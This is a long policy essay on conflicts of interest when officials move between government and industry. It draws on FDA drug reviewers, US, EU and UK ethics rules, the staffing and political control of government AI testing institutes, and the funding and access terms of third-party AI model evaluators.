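In 2016 the doctors Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad published a study in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, of where FDA drug reviewers later worked. They identified 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood-disease drugs for the agency between 2001 and 2010, then looked for their later jobs in personnel records, LinkedIn, company websites and medical papers. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, says they searched between December 2015 and February 2016. By then 27 people were still reviewers and two held other posts at the agency, according to TIME's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 15 of the 26 who had left went on to work or consult for drug companies.

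Those 15 people are 27% of the whole group, which is the better guide to how often a reviewer ends up in industry. They are also 58% of those who left, which is the better guide to where leavers go. Quoting "more than half" without adding "of those who left" makes the problem look about twice as large. Both figures may be too low, because Bien and Prasad could not trace eight people. If all eight had gone to industry, the shares would be 42% and 88%.

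Cancer reviewers may also be unusual. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry is 45-fold greater*, compared industry job advertisements in medical journals and found 45 times as many for cancer and blood specialists as for other medical specialties. As they point out in a correction, the number of advertisements is not the number of jobs, but a gap that large makes it risky to apply the 27% figure to people who review other products, such as skin creams.

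Bien and Prasad found no impropriety, as The Scientist's *Q&A* noted, but a count of jobs was unlikely to reveal any. They also could not tell how many people went straight from the FDA to a company. Their count treats a reviewer who spent five years at a university before advising a drug company the same as one who joined a company within days of leaving, though a two-year ban would affect only the second reviewer.

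The journalist Charles Piller, writing in Science (2018), traced 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left for new jobs. Eleven of the examiners were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated. His count leaves out everyone who stayed, so it can't show how common such moves are among all reviewers.

Yang followed a much larger group, and found that 142 of 724 reviewers had joined drug companies by May 2021.

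| Count | Reviewers | Share of all who went to industry | Share of leavers who went to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bien and Prasad | 55 in cancer and blood disease | 27% | 58% |
| Science | 16 who had left | Not counted | 69% |
| Yang | 724 in all specialties | 20% | About 41% |

Yang's figures are lower partly because someone who first reviewed a drug in 2018 had only a few years to leave. But the sample may have pushed the figures up. Yang could match only 724 of 1,738 names to reliable LinkedIn profiles, and people who hope to change jobs have more reason to keep a profile. If none of the other 1,014 joined a drug company, the share who did would be 8%.

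Political appointees need separate treatment because they usually expect to leave when the administration changes, whereas a reviewer may spend a whole career at FDA. The study of 807 health department appointees found that nearly a third left for industry. According to Harvard University, 53% of appointees in the office of the deputy secretary, which runs the department from day to day, went to the private sector. Carpenter suggested that companies may value the connections people make in such offices. The researchers took the appointees' names from a government list published every four years, so they may have missed people who came and went between editions.

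### Reviews by people who later left

Prasad believes reviewers have a lot of freedom, especially with cancer drugs. Many cancer trials measure something like tumour shrinkage instead of survival, and reviewers must judge whether that is good enough evidence of a benefit. Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner until 2011, disagreed. He told KFF Health News that so many people examine each decision that it would be very hard for one person to do something inappropriate without getting caught.

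Yang tested whether future job prospects affect reviews, using 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. Nobody outside FDA can see how hard a reviewer works or how lenient they are, so Yang used three substitutes:

- Approval at the first attempt, without an earlier rejection, might indicate leniency.
- A longer review, counted in days from submission to final approval, might indicate more effort.
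- More reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale might indicate that the review had been lax.

The analysis compares reviewers who later joined drug companies with other reviewers who handled applications from the same company. This controls for any lasting differences between companies, such as a habit of submitting poor applications. Yang also controlled for the year of approval, the type of application, the size of the review team and the number of Medicare patients who took the drug.

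| Measure | All who later joined industry | Junior reviewers | Senior reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the first attempt | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Length of review | 3% longer, or about 15 days | 5% longer | No clear difference |
| Side-effect reports | 10% more, on weak evidence | No clear difference | 17% more |

Junior reviewers seem to have tried to impress future employers with thorough work, while senior ones, who had more authority and less time, appear to have been more lenient. This fits the idea that job prospects can make officials either stricter or more lenient. But the 10% increase in side-effect reports is statistically significant only by a loose standard when the analysis includes the full set of controls, and the result for senior reviewers is firmer.

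All three measures also describe the whole team's review. A drug with six reviewers appears six times in the data, each time with the same approval date and side-effect reports, so the measures can't identify which reviewer, if any, was lax.

The reviewers' specialties could explain the pattern even if none of them were lenient. Cancer drugs often have severe side effects, and cancer specialists appear to have far more job options in industry. Reviewers of cancer drugs would then be more likely both to see many side-effect reports and to leave for industry. Yang does not control for the disease each drug treats, and the FDA does not assign reviewers at random, whereas the patent office assigns its examiners almost at random.

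A second test deals with this objection better because it compares different reviews by the same person. Yang assumed that people prefer to work near their old university or near the place where they eventually took a job, and checked whether reviewers treated companies in those places differently. When a company was half as far from a reviewer's eventual employer, its drugs had about 8% more side-effect reports and its reviews took slightly longer. Reviewers who later joined industry showed a similar pattern around their old universities, but those who did not join showed none, so affection for a college town is an unlikely explanation. However, companies cluster by type of medicine, which could account for part of the result.

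Only 32 of the 7,352 pairings of a reviewer with an application involved a company the reviewer later joined, so direct favours to a future employer would be hard to find in these data. This seems to conflict with Piller's figure of 11 out of 16 in Science, but his group was small and he included consultants. Yang suggests that post-employment rules may have discouraged such moves, or that the sample missed some of them.

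The companies appear to have benefited from these hires. As a company built up more experience among the former reviewers on its staff, FDA approved more of its applications at the first attempt and its later drugs had fewer side-effect reports. Yang attributes the better drugs mainly to junior recruits and the easier approvals to senior ones, but the difference between junior and senior recruits was not statistically significant for either measure. A company may also improve its research in other ways while it is hiring former reviewers.

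The FDA publishes only the applications it finally approved. KFF Health News reports that Bien and Prasad had the same problem because documents on denials were secret. Neither study could show whether reviewers who later joined industry let through drugs that their colleagues would have refused.

### What the law restricts

An FDA reviewer assessing the heart drug made by Alder, the invented company from the earlier example, might want to work there. Section 208, the criminal law that also covers outside advisers, bars her from working on Alder's application while she negotiates for a job. Federal ethics regulations apply sooner, normally requiring her to recuse herself once she sends Alder her CV. If she is senior enough to file a public financial disclosure, she must also notify ethics officials within three business days of starting negotiations. But if she only hopes that Alder will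 approach her one day, she can continue the review.

After she leaves, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code limits whom she may contact on her new employer's behalf.

| Who faces the ban | What they may not do for someone else | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving a specific party | Try to influence federal officials on that matter | Permanent |
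| Anyone who had official responsibility for such a matter in their last year | Try to influence federal officials on that matter | Two years |
| Senior staff, whom the law defines mainly by pay | Contact their former agency to seek official action on any matter | One year |
| Cabinet members and others at the very top | Contact their former department, or top officials elsewhere, to seek official action | Two years |

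None of these bans stops her from taking the job. She could start at Alder the day after she leaves FDA, as long as she never represents it to the government on the application she reviewed. If she had not been senior, she could also call her old colleagues about an Alder drug that she had never dealt with or supervised. As an exception to the bans, the law lets her give the agency purely scientific or technical information under the agency's own procedures. This is reasonable, since a former reviewer may understand a safety problem best, but in a technical field it can be hard to distinguish explaining data from arguing for a product.

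How much these rules restrict former officials depends on what counts as the same matter. Jeffrey Siegel oversaw the FDA's 2010 approval of Actemra, an arthritis drug from Genentech. Months later, he left to join Genentech and its parent company, Roche. He said the timing was coincidental. He later represented Roche before his former colleagues when it wanted to promote Actemra for new conditions. According to Science, he apparently complied with the law. An application for a new use can evidently count as a separate matter, although the drug, the company and many of the people involved may be the same.

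The one-year ban applies only to officials above a certain pay level, so it may miss some of those Yang worries about most. The senior group in Yang's study includes team leaders, who can shape a review without earning enough to count as senior under the law.

The European Union's staff rules can bar former employees from taking a job. They must tell their agency about any new job they take within two years of leaving. Mezher explains that the executive director of the European Medicines Agency can forbid work related to what the person did in their last three years there. Under the same staff rules, for 12 months after leaving, senior officials should not normally lobby former colleagues on matters they were responsible for. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require senior civil servants to seek approval for outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. The government can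 impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but as a condition of employment and not through the criminal law.

Similar rules cover British ministers, who can also eventually join companies they once dealt with. The health secretary from 2010 to 2012 later advised Roche on drug supply and pricing, according to *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost to the health service. The study cautions that such a move does not show that anyone acted in the industry's interests while in office.

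An EMA reviewer in the same position might therefore have to turn down Alder's offer, while the American could accept it. The European approach can address cases where the job itself is the problem. It also leaves more to managers' judgment, and they may not want to obstruct a colleague they have worked with for years.

### Advice behind the scenes

A contact ban does not cover advice that a former official gives inside the company. In July 2024, the *BMJ* published emails in which FDA ethics staff told two officials, without being asked, that they could still influence the agency indirectly after they left. Both had worked on COVID-19 vaccine approvals and were leaving for jobs at Moderna. Craig Holman of Public Citizen said that former officials could "even run a lobbying campaign" as long as they did not contact their old colleagues themselves, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights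 "critical loophole" in the revolving door*.

The *BMJ* asked FDA whether the emails might encourage indirect lobbying. A spokesperson answered "No", and said that work behind the scenes "does not necessarily equate to direct or indirect lobbying activities". Some of this work is indeed not lobbying, such as when a former reviewer tells a company to run a better trial. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner who now heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, suspected that the ethics staff were just doing their job. He objected to the policy, especially where a former official directs a company's work on a matter that he or she handled at FDA.

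Lurie is right to single out those matters. Nestle (2024), who writes about food policy, observes that a former official knows how to deal with annoying regulatory issues and probably still has friends at the agency. The contact ban limits how the official can use those friendships, but not the knowledge. Most of that knowledge is harmless or even useful to the public because, as Sharfstein argued, companies that understand what FDA requires tend to submit more complete applications. But the reviewer of a pending application also knows which colleagues had doubts about it and which questions they have not yet thought to ask. Confidentiality rules forbid her to pass this on, but nobody outside the company is likely to find out if she does.

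Section 207 already bars certain former officials, for one year, from aiding or advising anyone on trade and treaty negotiations they worked on, even if they never contact the government. Congress could extend this ban to drug applications. An investigator would struggle to prove what someone said in a company meeting, so the rule would work better if the company also had to keep the former official off the product team and certify that it had done so.

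In June 2024, American lawmakers instead proposed to bar former health officials from the boards of companies that make drugs, biological products or medical devices. None of the bills had passed when the *BMJ* published its investigation. A ban on board seats would cover some of the most visible cases, such as commissioners who become directors of drug companies, but not ordinary jobs like those at Moderna.

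Exit rules also do little about outside advisers, who already have other jobs. Science examined payments to 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees. Over nearly four years, 40 received more than $10,000 each in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve or from competing companies. Seven received more than $1 million. The FDA asks advisers to disclose a prospective employer but not payments they expect.

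The investigation did not compare these doctors with equally prominent specialists who had never advised the FDA, and companies might have paid them anyway. Even so, an adviser who expects such payments has some reason to stay on good terms with the industry. Some medical organisations ask the people who write their treatment guidelines to avoid payments from affected companies for a period afterwards. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, thought a similar rule for advisers was worth discussing, even if it risked losing some experts.

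### What a longer ban would cost

Curtis Wright's case shows why people ask for longer bans. According to The BMJ (2023), he led the FDA's 1995 approval of the opioid OxyContin, whose label described it as having less potential for misuse, and the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, made that wording central to its marketing. Wright later worked for Purdue. A long ban would have made that job less attractive to him, though it might not have changed the label. Florida has extended its cooling-off period to six years.

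A ban on taking the job would cost a departing official much more than a ban on contacting old colleagues. According to Yang, Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said that companies could pay the agency's staff twice what the agency paid them. For example, a reviewer earning $150,000 might be offered $300,000 (both salaries are invented).

| Two-year ban | What she does meanwhile | Pay she loses over two years |
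|---|---|---|
| All drug companies | Finds no other work | $600,000 |
| All drug companies | Works at a university for $170,000 a year | $260,000 |
| Only companies whose products she handled | Works at another drug company for $280,000 a year | $40,000 |

To keep recruitment as it was, the agency would have to make up this loss. In the middle row, if a new recruit has a one in five chance (close to Yang's figure) of leaving for industry after seven years, the expected loss is $52,000, or about $7,400 for each year of service. A 5% pay rise would cover it. Under the narrower ban in the bottom row, the expected loss is about $1,100 a year.

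But a recruit who already plans to move to industry would lose the full $260,000, which is about $37,000 a year, or a quarter of her salary. A 5% raise for everyone would do little to attract her and would overpay colleagues who mean to stay. The agency might be glad to put off such recruits if it wants people who will make a career there. If Yang is right about the junior reviewers, though, it might also lose some of its hardest workers. Paying leavers for the two years they must wait would direct the money to those who bear the loss, but it would also reward people for leaving.

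Regulators who hope for outside jobs seem to care a lot about exit rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that many kept their own salaries down to avoid restrictions, even though these mostly last a year and would still have let them take the job. A specialist agency should give this finding more weight than the small estimated effect of exit rules on recruitment across the public sector, because its recruits are the people most likely to get industry offers.

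A delay may also prevent fewer favours than its supporters hope. In the earlier example of an official with five years of higher pay to gain, a two-year ban would reduce the expected gain from leniency from $15,000 to $9,000, which is still more than the expected cost of $8,000. The ban would work much better if the company withdrew its offer and hired somebody else, which is quite likely when it needs help immediately. Margaret Hamburg said after she left FDA that she would not consider joining the board of any company it regulated "for a couple of years", but few junior reviewers could afford to make the same promise.

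An agency that lengthens its cooling-off period should exempt people it dismisses through no fault of their own, or pay them while they wait. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring 'Revolving Door' Debate Front and Center* reported in 2025 that the government was laying off 3,500 FDA staff. A two-year ban on industry jobs would have cost those people two years of their best available pay, though they did not choose to leave. Some would have had few other options, because few employers outside the industry need a specialist in drug applications. The agency should also apply the new rule only to future recruits, since current staff might otherwise hurry to leave before it took effect.

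For most drug reviewers, the best rule is probably a two-year ban on working for companies whose applications they handled, together with a ban on advising anyone about those applications. This would deal with the most worrying moves and leave plenty of other jobs open. Of the reviewers in Yang's study who went to industry, 61% had handled five applications or fewer, so the ban would have kept each of them out of at most five of the 452 companies that applied to FDA in those years. At a government institute that tests models from only five AI companies, the same rule would probably bar staff from all five.

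## Staffing government AI institutes

Many of the people who could test frontier AI models for a government have worked for the companies that make them, and could easily go back. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department, needs such people, as do the AI centre in the US Commerce Department and the European Commission's AI Office.

Under their general rules on leaving office, Britain and the EU can restrict which jobs former officials take, while the United States mostly restricts their contact with old colleagues. Managers applying the British or European rules to model evaluators face an awkward choice, because most jobs that suit evaluators are at companies the office deals with or at bodies that depend on such companies for access. A strict manager would keep leavers out of most suitable jobs for a while, and recruits who knew this would want higher pay or a very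 good reason to join.

### Why a researcher might leave a company for government

Geoffrey Irving had worked on machine learning for ten years, and had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, when he joined the British AI institute in April 2024. He is now its chief scientist. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to hear about the risks from people who understood them. He also thought he could achieve more there than in a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice favoured the institute.

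Pay plays no part in his account. The essay ends by inviting applications, so it is partly an advertisement, and it leaves out researchers who were put off by the salary. But it does describe the freedom to choose what to work on, which senior researchers value a good deal and a government can offer at little expense. When Irving asked what he would work on if other people were already doing the evaluations, someone replied "What do you think?" and he filled a whiteboard with topics.

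A rule against all past industry ties would have excluded him, but his opinions don't suggest much loyalty to his old employers. He writes that most people at AI companies mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. He also writes that he had felt uneasy about doing safety work that made AI advance faster. A company that disliked his appointment could more plausibly complain that he was biased against the industry than in favor of it.

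Recusal would also be difficult for someone in his job. He spends most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and in particular on whether people could lose control of it. If the institute decides that a certain kind of argument is too weak, the decision affects OpenAI, DeepMind and all their competitors. Even if he recused himself whenever a document named a former employer, he would still work on the questions that matter most to that employer.

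Shares cause a different problem for anyone who makes such a move, because shareholders in a private company often can't sell when they like. Suppose a researcher joins an institute that tests five companies' models, and her old employer won't let her sell her shares for nine months. If she doesn't test that company's models, she loses about a fifth of her work. But her shares might also gain value when a rival's model does badly in a test, so a strict rule would bar her from testing any of the five companies' models. The institute could put her on general research until she has sold, or let her start later, and either would be better than losing her.

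### The American centre and its dependence on goodwill

President Biden created the American office as the AI Safety Institute through an executive order in 2023. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

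When the centre was first renamed, the Commerce Department gave it duties that are in tension with each other. It was to look for security vulnerabilities in companies' AI systems. It was also to be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, help companies develop voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Even a scientist there with no shares and no past in industry would spend much of the week helping the companies, and might come to see things as they do. The arrangement has a practical reason, because the centre tests systems under voluntary agreements and a company that fell out with it could end its agreement.

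The centre has very little money for this work. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. (Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British institute getting almost six times as much.) At the top salary that METR advertises, $10 million would pay fewer than 20 people and leave nothing for computers. The work is also getting slower, because many models now act as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that checking the final answer is no longer enough. An agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, and an evaluator will find the mistake only by checking every step.

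OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which the centre clearly needs. But an office whose budget depends partly on companies lobbying for it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if they sincerely want a competent government tester.

That reason was already strong in early 2025, when Elon Musk was leading DOGE, a drive to cut federal jobs. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation and so were easy to dismiss. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credited their survival so far to resistance in Congress, general support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute, so Musk had influence over the jobs of people who might test his company's models. Rules about the staff's own shares or past employers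 would not have caught this conflict of interest, because it involved someone above them.

### Paul Christiano's work for OpenAI and the government

Paul Christiano has moved between OpenAI and government in both directions. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, and helped develop a widely used way of training models on human feedback. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and in 2024 joined the US government, where he became head of safety at the institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the charity and the company. The foundation's own announcement specifies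 that he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

He kept a role in government. The foundation's announcement described him as a senior adviser at the American centre, but Financial News (2026) reported that he had left the centre and still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. He most likely gave up the post of head of safety and stayed on as an adviser, as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes. His main job is now at the Alignment Research Center.

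According to the foundation, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations resolves a conflict that would remain if he avoided only OpenAI's models, because OpenAI competes with every other company whose models the centre tests and could benefit from a rival's bad result.

The recusal also removes Christiano from the centre's main work. He was the person Transformer named when it described the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The government can still ask him about general risks, or perhaps about research methods, but even that advice is hard to separate from matters that affect OpenAI. If he advises on how to test whether models can hack into a network, the centre will presumably use the test on OpenAI's models too. The safest course would be to publish a list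 of the subjects he still advises on, because outsiders otherwise have only OpenAI's account of how the recusal works.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and stresses that these figures are subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he asks people to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

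Financial News reported a suspicion that AI companies recruit from government and universities to influence policy. Christiano's statement doesn't settle whether OpenAI hired him for that reason, because it covers only his own motives. OpenAI gains a director who knows how the government tests models and whom officials respect, which would be useful even if he never spoke to an official on its behalf. But he also says publicly that the company's safety work is inadequate, and if OpenAI had wanted only influence in Washington, it could have chosen someone less critical.

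His case is a difficult one for exit rules. He had worked on the government's evaluations of frontier models, so a two-year ban on joining companies whose products he had handled would probably have kept him off the board. The public would have lost a well-informed critic inside OpenAI when he thinks the danger is close. A government could exempt posts that consist only of overseeing safety, but companies would soon describe other jobs that way, so the government would have to limit the exemption to people who hold no shares in the company, whose pay does not depend on its success, and who have no part in its dealings with the government.

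### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has a stricter rule for its outside advisers. Article 68 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates a scientific panel to support the AI Office and requires the panel's members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must publicly declare their interests and may not take instructions from anyone in this work. The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a serious risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate models.

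Christiano could not meet that standard while he sits on OpenAI's board. Someone in Irving's position is harder to judge, because he no longer works for an AI company and the article gives no look-back period. The AI Office therefore has to settle in its own procedures how long a past job counts. Counting past jobs indefinitely would exclude nearly everyone who has seen a frontier model built, while disregarding them as soon as they end would let an engineer join the panel within days of leaving a company.

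The definition of "provider" may cause more problems than the look-back period. Under the Act, a provider does not have to be a company or charge for its product. A university that releases an AI tool for hospitals could be a provider, and a strict official might then exclude all its professors. The European Medicines Agency's solution for university hospitals would also work here, excluding only the people in the unit that makes the product.

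These conditions apply to the panel's members, who are outside advisers. The AI Office's own officials come under the EU's general staff rules, so an official could have a tie that would disqualify an outside expert from the panel. This is slightly odd, because the officials are closer to the decisions.

### Borrowed staff and hired testers

A government that can't recruit enough specialists may be able to borrow them. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and certain other organisations lend people to federal agencies. A statistician on loan keeps her university post, which makes a short spell in government less risky for her, and the agency gets someone it could not have hired outright.

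Senator Ted Cruz criticized this arrangement in 2024 in letters to federal agencies about AI staff they had recruited through it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He argued that the staff might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations’ funders", and named the donor Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. His letters were about people working on AI policy across the government, but the same objection could apply to lent evaluators.

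Cruz was right to consider who funds the employer. An ethics officer learns very little from a declaration that lists only "university" if a single AI company funds the laboratory and the lent researcher will need that money when she returns. The agency should ask the lender who its main funders are, and keep her away from matters that affect them. But Cruz went much further, claiming that large technology companies were using these staff to advance an anti-competitive agenda. To show that, he would need evidence that lent staff gave different advice from their colleagues on questions where the funders stood to gain. Evidence that staff and funders share opinions would prove little, because donors tend to support people who already agree with them.

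The US institute tried another substitute in February 2025, when it authorised Scale AI to test models on its behalf. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, mainly supplies data that other companies use to train their models. It was the first outside evaluator to be authorised in this way, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The company and the institute were to write the test criteria together, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have its model tested once and choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world.

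The agreement addressed a real shortage of testing capacity. Until then the institute's voluntary testing had involved only large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but smaller developers could now have their models tested too. Scale AI argued that governments would have to spend time and money on their own testing facilities and would probably still not meet demand.

But Scale AI sells training data to the kind of company it was going to test. If a customer's model does well in mathematics, the score is good publicity for both the customer and Scale AI. Nothing suggests that Scale AI would have falsified a score, which would have risked its reputation. It had more room for influence when it helped to write the criteria, because a supplier naturally thinks that the skills its data teaches are the important ones. The subjects announced were fairly harmless, but the same arrangement would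 be more worrying for a test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon, because the customer wants a low score.

Letting developers choose whether to share their results could mislead the institute even if every test were perfect. Suppose ten developers each have a model tested and three of the models fail. All seven developers whose models passed share their results, but only one of the other three does. The institute sees one failure in eight results, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. It could have avoided this by requiring Scale AI to send it every result. Some developers would then have refused to take part, but the institute would at least have known who they were.

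### Political control of the American centre

The politicians who oversee an institute can change or bury its findings even if it has no company ties. Rules against owning shares or holding company jobs don't prevent this. The American centre's recent history shows how quickly political control can grow, as reported by Transformer, AP and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item that relays a report by The Information.

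| Month in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns as head after four days; at about this time, Lutnick invites two White House officials to help manage the centre |
| May | The Commerce Department takes down a web page section on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft |
| June | The administration stops the centre from publishing its assessments of models |
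| August | Members of Congress start asking why |
| October | The Information reports a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House |
| November | AP reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office |

Burns's successor resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since.

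AP's account of the reporting arrangement, which PBS News carried on 8 November, relies on two former officials who would not give their names for fear of reprisals against current staff. That would be thin evidence by itself, but The Information's October report of the planned transfer supports it, and the source for that report was a White House official. The official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages.

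The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. It also promised continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people". It neither confirmed nor denied that the centre's staff now answer to the White House.

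There is a respectable case for the change. Elected leaders are entitled to direct the government's work, and some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has certainly lacked influence, and its scientists' independence does the public no good if nobody consults them. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested one of them itself only days before that model went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which it attributed to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including several business leaders.

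Britain's institute also works close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director. According to Transformer, these links help explain why the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Leung's two jobs could conflict if the institute found a fault in a model the prime minister wanted to promote. But outsiders can see much of what the institute finds. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

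Publication therefore seems a better test of political independence than distance from the head of government. If the British institute published nothing about a model, people would notice. Since June nobody outside the American government has been able to tell whether the centre found nothing wrong with a model, found something and kept it secret, or never tested it. AP reported that critics feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the ban on publication would make an alteration very hard to detect.

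The critics' fear also shows how the two kinds of independence can affect each other. A company with no allies among the centre's scientists may have some in the White House, and no one's declaration of interests would record a telephone call there. Political control can also hurt a company, because an evaluator who remembers why Burns lost his post may hesitate to report that an Anthropic model did well.

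Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration is treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for secrecy. Some secrecy is justified, since nobody should publish the exact questions that led a model to give useful advice about a pathogen. But the centre could still publish the name of each model it tested, the date, the subjects covered, how long the evaluators had and whether they found a serious problem. Car safety officials in the same government run crash tests and share the data with the public, as AP points out, and manufacturers have come to accept this.

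The new arrangement may not give the centre steady direction. The three officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By 23 November Cairncross was no longer in the post and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was filling it temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force. A scientist at the centre who disagreed with an instruction that autumn might have struggled to tell who had given it. A written chain of command would help, as would a rule that requests to change a finding must be made in writing.

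## Choosing outside evaluators for frontier AI companies

The American government's AI centre has published none of its assessments since June 2026, so the public learns about the risks of frontier models mainly from the companies and the third-party evaluators they give access to. A company chooses these evaluators, decides what they may see and need not invite them back. Anyone hiring an evaluator, or deciding how far to trust one, should examine those terms as well as the people doing the evaluation.

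An evaluator's ties to a company matter more in this field because its methods are unsettled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure test results mean much outside the test settings. Evaluators of frontier models have to choose their tests and interpret ambiguous answers, and a wish to please the company could influence either.

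### Four dependencies to check

An evaluator may depend on a company for money, for its staff's past or future jobs, for access to models and for permission to publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of these arrangements, not just of the evaluators. This is a useful correction to conflict-of-interest rules that cover only individuals, because a team with no industry ties can still produce a misleading report if the company chooses which models the team sees and deletes findings it dislikes.

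| Dependency | What to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who pays, what share of income each company supplies, and whether payment depends on the findings | One company supplies most of the income |
| Staff ties | Past jobs, consulting, shares and job talks, at rivals as well as at the company under review | The evaluator declares only current jobs |
| Access | Which models the evaluator sees, for how long, and who decides on renewal | The terms are secret or the company can end them at will |
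| Publication | Who may remove material, and on what grounds | The company may remove anything that is not already public |

Outsiders often know least about the access evaluators have to a model. When *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* applied its questions to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents, the public record did not show how long the access lasted or whether it was renewable. Evaluators can publish such details themselves. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, reports which versions of a model it had access to. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if a user bypassed them. Its public reports state when the access was not good enough to support a judgment.

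SecureBio also has a sensible rule on publication. It shows a company the report in advance, and the company can identify confidential business information to be removed. The company cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

### Donations or market fees

METR takes no money from frontier AI companies or their staff. Its supporters include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But AI companies give it "significant free tokens" (the units by which they charge for using their models), which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

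Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for the market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work where the payment depends on the outcome, as well as any other grants or investments from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also recuses staff from evaluating the models of any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

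Donor-funded and fee-charging evaluators face different losses if a company cuts them off after a harsh report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor-funded evaluator spends $20 million a year and also receives free tokens worth $2 million from each of three companies. Replacing one company's tokens would take a tenth of its budget. A fee-charging evaluator with an income of $20 million and four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income. It could reduce that risk by finding more clients, but there are only a handful of frontier AI companies. Either evaluator could also lose access to the company's unreleased models, which it could not regain by paying. METR's refusal of fees does not protect it from losing this access, which may be the most serious threat.

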